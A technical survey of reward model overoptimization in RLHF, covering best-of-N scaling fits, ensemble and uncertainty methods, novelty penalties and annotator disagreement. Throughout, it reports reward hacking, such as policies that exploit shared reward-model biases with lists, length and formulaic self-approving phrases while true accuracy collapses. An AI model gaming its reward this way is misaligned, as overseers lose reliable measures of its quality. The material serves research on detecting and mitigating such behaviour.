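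The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers used 128 prompts held out from training to find the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. They then fitted four curves to the peaks from ten values of M. For the smallest proxy, the table gives each curve's R², the share of the variation in peak reward that the curve accounts for.

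| Peak reward rises in line with | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

Across all proxies, the predicted curve had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 on noiseless labels. On noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the R² was about 0.95 to 0.96. Reweighting the samples to imitate KL-penalized reinforcement learning gave almost the same results as best-of-N.

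These results rule out growth as fast as √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M for the smallest proxy. For M between 600 and 300,000, √(log M) plotted against log M departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its range. Tests on the larger proxies favoured √(log M) when the labels were noiseless. The gold rewards were skewed on the four prompts that the researchers examined, so the fit does not seem to depend on exact normality.

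The fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they support the advice about K only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the result may not apply to adding comparisons on the same prompts. They did not train any policies or use human labels.

### A second reward model as a check

Gold labels are expensive to collect throughout a training run, so Bai and colleagues tried a cheaper check. They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one model and scored the resulting policy with the other. Because each model's scores include an arbitrary constant, they first subtracted that model's average score on several thousand held-out samples.

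The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the checking model did. Larger reward models were more robust. A developer could run this check throughout training and stop when the scores diverge.

The gap between the two models' scores measures only the errors they don't share. Suppose each score is the sum of the true reward, an error common to both models, and an error specific to that model, all independent and normally distributed. Selecting for high scores from one model raises each part of its score in proportion to that part's variance. The checking model's score rises by the same amount as the true reward and the common error combined, so neither contributes to the gap. If two thirds of the error variance is common, the gap is only a third of the overestimate.

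Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model probably share many errors, because they start with the same associations between style and quality. Splitting the comparisons between the model being optimized against and the model used to check it doesn't change that starting point or the annotators. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models' failures may be correlated, as they may be in ensembles of reward models. In one of their examples, the reward models strongly preferred a well-written but subtly wrong account of US elections to an honest admission of not knowing. A checking model from the same base might well make the same mistake.

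When crowdworkers chatted with snapshots of the policy and judged its replies, its quality improved much less than the reward model had predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy wrote only the last reply in each training conversation, after other models had produced the rest, whereas the crowdworkers' conversations also contained earlier replies from the models under test. Scoring the training conversations with a second reward model would not reveal this difference.

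### New exploits beyond the trial range

Extrapolation assumes that errors beyond the pilot's range continue the trend within it. The successful prediction up to N = 60,000 suggests that this can hold on average, but a pilot, like a holdout, can miss rare exploits. If one response in 100,000 contains an exploit that always gets the top score, a pilot with 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts has a 15% chance of including such a response, while best-of-60,000 would return one 45% of the time.

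*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) describes a way to predict the highest reward model score among many responses from a much smaller sample, by assuming that the upper end of the score distribution is normal. The method needs no gold labels, but it predicts the score rather than the true reward, so it doesn't show how wrong the reward model is. The assumption also leaves out a separate cluster of rare, very high scores, which an exploit could produce.

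Averages can also hide exploits that have already begun. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) followed 64 prompts through the training of small GPT-2-scale models and counted cases where the reward model's score rose between checkpoints while a Claude judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 training settings, this happened on individual prompts but not in the averages. Some of these cases are probably noise, because even a tiny fall counted. In the most aggressive setting, all four combinations of rising and falling scores were about equally common, at 26 to 37 cases each.

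Abahana also trained a classifier to predict these cases from measurements at the earlier checkpoint. Given one case of reward hacking and one other transition, it gave the reward hacking case the higher risk score 82% of the time. But the same prompts and training runs appeared in both its training and test data, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a new run.

The training recipe, as well as the policy and the reward model, can affect when exploitation starts. *SimHack* (2026) defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward. The same initial policy had very different onset times under different training recipes, so examining that policy alone was not enough to predict onset. Onset can also differ between repeated runs of one recipe, so the method predicts a range of onset times instead of a single step.

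Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their results to more capable systems, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically and the curves might not hold for models that could. This limitation is serious now that models are far more capable than those of 2022.

### From selection to training

A best-of-N pilot can also mislead if the real run uses reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, and far more before overoptimization began. A best-of-N peak at a KL of 4 therefore doesn't mean that reinforcement learning should stop there. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against the reward model's score rather than KL. Even then, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in score to match best-of-N's gold reward,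 and later reached a higher gold peak.

Best-of-n selection sometimes gives better results than reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning. This may be because generating 64 answers let it visit many more websites. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the reward models that were best for selection also produced some of the worst policies in PPO training.

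A short pilot run with the real training method avoids this mismatch, but it can still end too early. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies for creative writing against AI judges, using a form of DPO that keeps collecting new responses from the policy. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings as Elo scores, which summarize wins in head-to-head comparisons. One policy, trained against a specially trained judge that reasoned before its verdict, peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the off-the-shelf version of that judge scored 542 at the same step. A developer who stopped the pilot near the first policy's peak would have chosen the worse judge for a run of 460 steps.

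Testing on a smaller policy may also give the wrong stopping point, because a larger policy may peak at a different step. With the trained reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130, the 4-billion one near step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, but the results don't directly conflict because steps and KL are different measures.

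In several other runs, the gold rating was still at or near its highest point when measurements ended. A pilot run like these shows little or no decline from which to estimate β, so any predicted peak depends heavily on the assumed formula.

The gold ratings themselves may also be misleading. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories at the peak of one apparently successful run had the same opening line. All the judges and policies came from the Qwen3 family. The gold judge had favoured judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, but a different Qwen3 model preferred the stories from those judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons across two settings. A developer who relies on a model for gold labels should therefore have people read some of the optimized outputs before trusting the curve.

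### Retraining between shorter runs

A developer can also reduce how far they have to extrapolate. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly every week, using new human comparisons of responses from the latest policies. To test whether the new data helped, they trained one policy with about 44,000 of the original comparisons and another with an equally large mixture of old and new ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

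Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of such rounds. If α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds raises the final true reward by β · d · log k. In the earlier example, with β = 0.2 and a peak at d = 4.5, four rounds would add about 1.2 to a gain of 0.9. They did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

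## Disagreement among reward models

Bai and colleagues' check with a second reward model can be extended to an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same task. A developer scores each response with every model and measures how much the scores differ. This requires no gold labels, so it can be done before training a policy and on any number of responses. But, like the check with two models, it can't reveal errors that all the models share.

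### Turning scores into an error estimate

Developers usually train about five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. Some researchers also use bootstrapping, which gives each model its own random resample of the comparisons.

The developer should centre the scores before comparing them, because each model's scores for a prompt can be shifted by an arbitrary constant. Suppose one model scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do. The standard deviation across models is then large even if they all rank the responses identically, and the lowest score always comes from the same model. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt removes the shift, and the training penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues introduced reduces it during training. *RewardUQ*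 (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, describes this penalty as crucial and often overlooked.

The developer can then use the mean score, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation (SD). In the boiled-egg example, the clear answer has a true reward of 8 and the apology has a true reward of 0. Five models might score them like this:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | SD | Minimum | Mean minus SD |
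|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 8, 8, 7, 9, 8 | 8 | 0.7 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Apology, if the models disagree | 14, 9, 4, 10, 8 | 9 | 3.6 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Apology, if the models agree | 9, 10, 9, 8, 9 | 9 | 0.7 | 8 | 8.3 |

If the models disagree about the apology, the mean still selects it, but the minimum and the mean minus SD select the clear answer. If the models agree, all three rules select the apology.

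A simple identity shows what disagreement can bound. For any response,

average squared error of the models = squared error of their mean + variance of their scores

Here the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the apology, the two terms are 81 and 10.4 if the models disagree, and 81 and 0.4 if they agree. Disagreement therefore puts a lower limit on the models' average error, but the error can be large even when they agree.

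Disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. It doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the labels. If annotators split evenly between two responses and the dataset contains many such labels, all the models learn to score the two equally, so they agree.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Each of their models predicts a mean and a standard deviation for several qualities of a response, such as helpfulness and coherence. The predicted standard deviations represent aleatoric uncertainty, and the largest gap between the scores of three models represents epistemic uncertainty. They report that scores with low uncertainty were far more reliable, and that using only those scores in training produced better policies. A cut-off for the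 largest gap has to take the number of models into account, because with normally distributed scores the expected gap is 1.7 standard deviations for three models and 2.3 for five.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this extra computation as a reason to look for uncertainty estimates that developers can add to an existing reward model.

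One method that needs less compute trains several output layers, or heads, on top of one frozen language model. The language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and each head turns the embedding into a score. The language model uses most of the compute, but it runs only once for each response. In the version *RewardUQ* tested, a training penalty keeps each head close to its own random starting point, which helps keep the heads different from one another.

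Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead gives each member of the ensemble its own small trainable matrices, which are added to the layers of the language model, so the members can differ in how they process the text as well as in how they score it. Dropout needs only one trained network. The developer scores the same response several times, with a random part of the network switched off each time, and measures how much the scores vary.

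A Bayesian last layer replaces the ensemble with a formula. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, and the method estimates how precisely the training data determine the weights. The standard deviation of the score is

u = √(z′H⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)′

The sum runs over the training pairs, where z⁺ is the embedding of the preferred response and z⁻ is the embedding of the rejected one. I is the identity matrix, λ sets how close to zero the weights are assumed to be before training, and w is larger for pairs that the model scores almost equally. Many implementations set w to 1 to save computation, as *RewardUQ* does.

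Suppose z has only two components, clarity and apology. In 100 training pairs, the two responses differ only by one unit of clarity, and in one other pair they differ only by one unit of apology. With λ = 1 and w = 1, H has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One unit of clarity gives u = 0.10 and one unit of apology gives u = 0.71, so the formula correctly assigns more uncertainty to the apology score.

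If 100 pairs had differed in apology instead of one, u for an apology would also be 0.10, whichever responses the annotators preferred, because the labels don't appear in the formula when w = 1. A small u therefore means that the training data contained plenty of relevant comparisons, but training on them may still have led the model to overrate apologies.

### How well disagreement tracks error

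Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether reward models disagree most where they are most wrong. They trained ensembles of small language models on human comparisons of summaries, using bootstrapping and a different random output layer for each member. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, meaning the probabilities roughly matched how often annotators preferred each summary.

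To measure the errors, they trained a separate reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for ensembles of 3 models and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

With a rank correlation of 0.36, disagreement predicts error somewhat, but too weakly to identify most of the largest errors. If both were normally distributed with this correlation, the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement would include only about a quarter of the 10% with the largest errors.

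Disagreement didn't help choose training data either. Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to select 4,096 comparisons for labelling, each from 16 random candidates. Picking the candidate with the most disagreement each time gave no significant improvement over picking at random. They note that a similar method had often worked in simulated robotics and Atari games, and suspect that their ensembles did poorly because every member started from the same pretrained language model and stayed too similar to it.

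### Ensembles during optimization

Even a weak signal might be useful if the policy exploits the errors that cause the most disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues found encouraging evidence of this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. The labels came from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate disagreement among annotators.

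In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, optimizing the minimum of the ensemble's scores, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance, did not lead to any overoptimization. Optimizing the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result from a single reward model.

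In PPO training without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization took a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

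With noisy labels, training against the mean of the models' scores raised the variance among them about 2.5-fold, so the policy was moving toward responses on which the models disagreed. Subtracting the variance from the reward as a penalty limited the rise to about 20%. But low disagreement after training with this penalty is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because the training itself rewarded the policy for finding responses on which the models agree.

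### Different pretraining helps

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found that ensembles helped less. They pretrained five language models of each size from scratch, each with a different seed, and fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare pretraining ensembles, whose members come from different pretraining runs, with fine-tuning ensembles, whose members come from the same pretraining run.

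Comparing reward models from the same pretraining run misses some of their errors. One test used 3-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries. The average score rose by 2.21 under the model that made the selection, by 1.96 under other models from the same pretraining run, and by only 1.68 under models from different runs. Comparison within the same run therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as comparison across runs.

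The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the base policy, as judged by a larger reward model. All the reward models in the table have 3 billion parameters.

| Selection method | Summaries, best-of-64 | Dialogue, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus SD | 89.5% | 79.7% |
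| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

For summaries, the pretraining ensemble eliminated about a third of the single model's losses, and the fine-tuning ensemble eliminated about a seventh. The conservative rules did slightly worse than the mean, except for summaries with the smallest reward models, where they did slightly better. So most of the benefit here came from averaging out errors rather than penalizing disagreement.

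Reinforcement learning still led to overoptimization, even with an ensemble. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger reward model's average score from −0.34 to −0.82 with a pretraining ensemble of the smallest models, and from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single small model. These figures may understate the problem because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data. Using PaLM 2, a general language model, as the judge instead revealed more reward hacking.

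### Errors that all the models share

Some of the policies developed habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format. That share rose to about 50% after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, and also against three of the individual models. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong.

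Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. There, all the models may wrongly extend the same pattern. Suppose five models have learned to add between 0.9 and 1.1 points for each extra sentence. For 20 extra sentences, they add between 18 and 22 points. The models disagree more as length increases, but even the lowest score keeps rising, so neither the minimum nor the mean minus SD would stop the policy from writing more.

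Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved in 2026 that averaging reward models reduces their independent errors but not their shared ones. Suppose the same training process independently produces n reward models, and a policy is optimized against their average. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimized against the average of infinitely many such models. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. If the infinite average is unbiased, the policy approaches the best one possible for the given KL penalty. Otherwise, it approaches a policy optimized for the shared bias.

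They did not test ensembles experimentally. The constant in front of 1/√n can be enormous when the KL penalty is weak, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide how many models to train.

In a simpler example, suppose that each score is the true reward plus a shared error with standard deviation 3 and an independent error with standard deviation 4. The typical error of the average of n models is then √(3² + 4²/n):

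| Number of models | Independent error of the average | Shared error | Total error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.0 |

If a developer used the disagreement among 16 models to estimate the error of the models' average, the estimate would be 1, but the actual error would be 3.2. With 100 models, the actual error would be about 7.5 times the estimate.

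If the true reward is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5, an ensemble of five models provides about 75% of the improvement in best-of-N that an infinitely large one would. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues saw little benefit beyond four or five models. The example is optimistic, though, because with normal errors the true reward never falls as N increases. A preference for apologies or lists that the reward models share can do more damage than normal errors.

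A developer with gold labels can estimate the error that the models share. Suppose the average of the 16 models has a mean squared error of 10 against gold labels, and the variance among the models is 16. Averaging divides that variance by 16, so independent errors account for 1 of the 10. The remaining 9 is shared error, with a standard deviation of 3. The scores and labels must be on a common scale, and noise in the labels would count as shared error. The estimate applies only to the kind of responses that the labellers saw.

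### Comparing uncertainty estimates

*RewardUQ* compared several heads, LoRA ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian last layer under the same conditions. It used three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and measured performance on the original RewardBench. The reward models started from either general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

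Each method gives every response a range of plausible scores, the predicted score plus or minus a multiple of u. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. The study then combined accuracy and confidence into one number:

confident correct / (correct + 0.2 × wrong) − confident wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × correct)

Suppose a method ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and is confident in 600 of those correct rankings and in 50 of its 200 mistakes. Its result is 600/840 − 50/360 = 0.58. The 50 confident mistakes are the dangerous ones for optimization because a penalty on uncertainty would hardly affect them.

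The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but several heads did better on one of the three datasets. The model's size and starting point mattered most. Methods that keep the language model frozen benefited greatly from starting with a Skywork reward model, while LoRA and dropout, which retrain more of the network, depended less on the starting point. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

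The study deliberately did not optimize any policies, so it doesn't show which estimates would prevent overoptimization. This matters especially for its advice to start from an existing reward model, because all the heads then inherit that model's biases, which a benchmark of ordinary responses may not reveal. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that a more varied set of starting models would be safer under optimization, even if it did slightly worse on a benchmark.

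### A panel of AI evaluators

A panel of models from different developers didn't prevent reward hacking in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), even though such models should share fewer errors than models that differ only in their random seeds. Rentschler and Roberts trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems without telling it the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" when asked whether the Qwen model's answer was correct.

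When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy first rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer, or included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found patterns that most of the evaluators scored highly.

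This average should have given a lot of influence to a single evaluator that disagreed with the others. If three evaluators assign a 99% probability to "Yes" and the fourth assigns 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned 31%. But the experiment didn't test using the minimum score as the reward or adding an explicit penalty for disagreement, and one of the four evaluators was the policy itself, so the result doesn't show that every kind of mixed ensemble would fail.

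Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding extra evaluators. Including the true answer in 1% of the evaluator's prompts largely prevented the collapse, and at 10%, accuracy remained stable.

### Measuring novelty instead

Another approach measures how unusual a response is instead of comparing several scores. Reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar responses, so a response unlike the training data might deserve a lower score even if the models in an ensemble agree on it. The Bayesian last layer partly does this, since u grows when a response has features that rarely varied in the training comparisons.

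*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measures novelty with a second, smaller network, called a predictor, trained to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The predictor's error should be small on responses like those it was trained on and larger on unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score.

Ideally, the typical responses would come from the reward model's own training data. Yu and colleagues instead sampled them from the base policy on training problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and the responses did not need labels.

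The experiments tested the method with best-of-N on three benchmarks, using a small Llama model as the base policy. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Low novelty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
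| Both combined | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The novelty penalty reduced the decline on all three benchmarks. On the two harder ones, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model, which suggests that low novelty was itself a good sign of a correct answer. Formatting may be part of the reason. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular form, and in one example the penalty demoted a wrong answer that didn't use it. The penalty may help less on open-ended tasks, where good answers have less in common.

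A predictor that reproduces the representation more accurately isn't necessarily better at detecting novelty. The larger predictors had about half the error of the smaller ones on typical responses, but their accuracy at N = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger predictors also reproduced unusual responses well, which made those responses harder to tell apart from typical ones. Replacing the reward model's representation with a randomly initialized network worked much worse.

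Yu and colleagues prove that a novelty penalty can beat ordinary best-of-N in a simplified model. The proof assumes that the reward model is wrong only about unfamiliar features of a response. A real reward model can also be wrong about familiar features, and a novelty penalty doesn't correct those errors. The penalty can also reject a good answer for being unusual.

The list-format answers show how a policy could exploit such an error without producing anything novel. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were already lists, so a single list would look familiar. Optimization changed how often the policy used lists, which a score for a single response can't detect.

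## Disagreement among human annotators

Reward models trained on the same comparisons also share the mistakes and tastes of the people who labelled them. Some of these mistakes and differences in taste show up as disagreement when several people label the same pair. This disagreement limits the accuracy a developer can measure. It can also indicate careless labelling, or prompts on which people want different things and no single true reward exists. Developers can't use disagreement to detect a mistake that all the annotators make.

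### How often annotators agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most recent detailed figures, based on individual annotators' labels from two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Preferences diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them were indifferent or had only slight preferences. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

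Older projects reported simple agreement rates. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives these as 73% for general instructions and 76% for summaries. Two annotators guessing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time, so these figures aren't comparable with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

A published agreement rate can also overstate how much annotators agreed if the dataset leaves out pairs with high disagreement, as the original release of HelpSteer2 did. Zhang and colleagues put those pairs back. Agreement also falls when two responses are similar in quality, so it may be lower for an optimized policy whose responses are all fairly good.

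### Correcting accuracy for noisy labels

Suppose each label is right with probability q and annotators make mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = q² + (1 − q)²

Suppose annotators choose between two responses, err independently, and are each correct with the same probability q, which is at least 1/2. If two of them agree at rate A, then q = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. For an agreement rate of 75%, q is about 0.85, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 85% of the labels. If each label were the majority vote of three such annotators, a perfect model would match about 94%.

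A reward model with true accuracy t matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability t·q + (1 − t)(1 − q). Setting this equal to the observed accuracy and solving for t gives

t = (observed accuracy + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

With q = 0.854, an observed accuracy of 72% corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.574/0.707, or about 81%. The correction also multiplies the margin of error by 1/(2q − 1), so ±2.8 points on 1,000 labels becomes ±3.9.

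The result depends heavily on why annotators disagree. Every row of the table has the same 75% agreement rate and 72% observed accuracy.

| Source of the disagreement | Observed accuracy of a perfect reward model | True accuracy of this reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Every label has the same 15% chance of being wrong | 85% | 81% |
| Annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and split evenly on the rest, as a matter of taste | 75% | 94% on the unanimous half, undefined on the rest |
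| Ordinary mistakes, plus 10% of pairs where nine in ten annotators pick the worse response | 77% | 71% |

The last row assumes that the reward model has learned the annotators' shared mistake and always repeats it. The correction then raises the estimate from 72% to 81%, although the true accuracy is slightly below 72%. Shared mistakes make annotators agree, so the labels look more reliable than they are, and the reward model is marked correct when it repeats those mistakes.

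### Estimating each annotator's reliability

The correction treats all annotators as equally careful. Dawid and Skene introduced a method in 1979 that estimates each person's reliability from the labels alone. The basic idea is that careful annotators agree with other people more often. If two annotators are right with probabilities q₁ and q₂ and make independent mistakes, their agreement rate A₁₂ satisfies

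2A₁₂ − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

Three annotators give three such equations, which is enough to find all three reliabilities. Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of pairs and with Carl on 58%, while Ben and Carl agree on 52%. Ana's reliability is then 90%, and Ben's and Carl's are 60% each. If Ben and Carl prefer one response and Ana prefers the other, the majority is probably wrong. The odds are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 4 to 1 in Ana's favour.

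The equations have a second solution, in which Ana is right 10% of the time, the others are right 40% of the time, and every inferred label is reversed. Both solutions give the same agreement rates, so the method has to assume that annotators are usually right.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied a fuller version to preference data in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they would report each verdict (first response better, tie, second response better) for each possible true verdict. The algorithm uses these tables to infer the probable true verdicts, updates the tables based on those verdicts, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

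An annotator's reliability is their average probability of reporting the true verdict, which would be 0.33 for someone guessing. The mean was 0.65 for the 227 annotators of MultiPref, and most of the very low scores belonged to people who had labelled few pairs. The mean for HelpSteer2 was 0.62, but that dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Each label's position in the record was used instead, so these scores may not describe individual people.

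The share of pairs classified as ties rose from about 12% with ordinary aggregation to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Models trained on the remaining pairs, with less weight on those where reliable annotators disagreed, usually did better on chat benchmarks. Removing the same ties from a holdout set would probably also raise the measured accuracy, even if the reward model did not change.

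Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has a true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. An annotator with consistent but unusual tastes therefore gets a low reliability score, and the algorithm gives their labels little influence.

### When annotators want different things

Annotators often appear to disagree because their tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in samples of diverging pairs from both datasets into ten categories, with more than one allowed per pair. The preferred amount of detail was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, which one annotator may notice and another miss, contributed to 14% and 24%. The researchers assigned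 these causes themselves and agreed with one another only moderately (kappa just under 0.6).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from users who are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers a response's value by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Mentioning it raises the average value by 1.2 points, but the reward model learns to score it lower, because 80% of the labels go against it and comparisons show which response each person prefers but not by how much.

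When annotators disagree, a reward model trained in the standard way on their comparisons provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses and a reward model that can fit any scores.

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Response B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A. If the data contained only A and B, A would score higher. The highest-scoring response therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included, even with perfectly careful annotators and no shortage of data. The 60% could also make A score highest by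 falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive for such misreporting.

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models on several human preference datasets separately and found that a model trained on one could do worse on the others. Some of the apparent error on a holdout may therefore come from differences between groups of annotators or the instructions they were given.

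### How reward models flatten disagreement

When a reward model gives two responses the same score, annotators may all find them equally good, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. In practice, reward models often give two responses clearly different scores even when annotators are split between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses indicates that annotators disagree about them. They measured how often a divisive pair had a smaller gap than a pair with high agreement, so guessing would give 0.5. The results for standard reward models were between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote made almost no difference.

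AI judges also often favored one response when annotators disagreed. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which annotators diverged and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. When annotators were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A policy optimized against this judge would learn to favor compliance in cases where people disagree about whether to comply.

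Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each response. They tested this on data collected under two sets of instructions, one asking annotators to prefer helpful answers and the other harmless ones. They could use the predicted ranges to identify where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing responses with a wide range also made the reward model less likely to favour jailbroken answers, which a chatbot gives after a user tricks it into ignoring its safety training.

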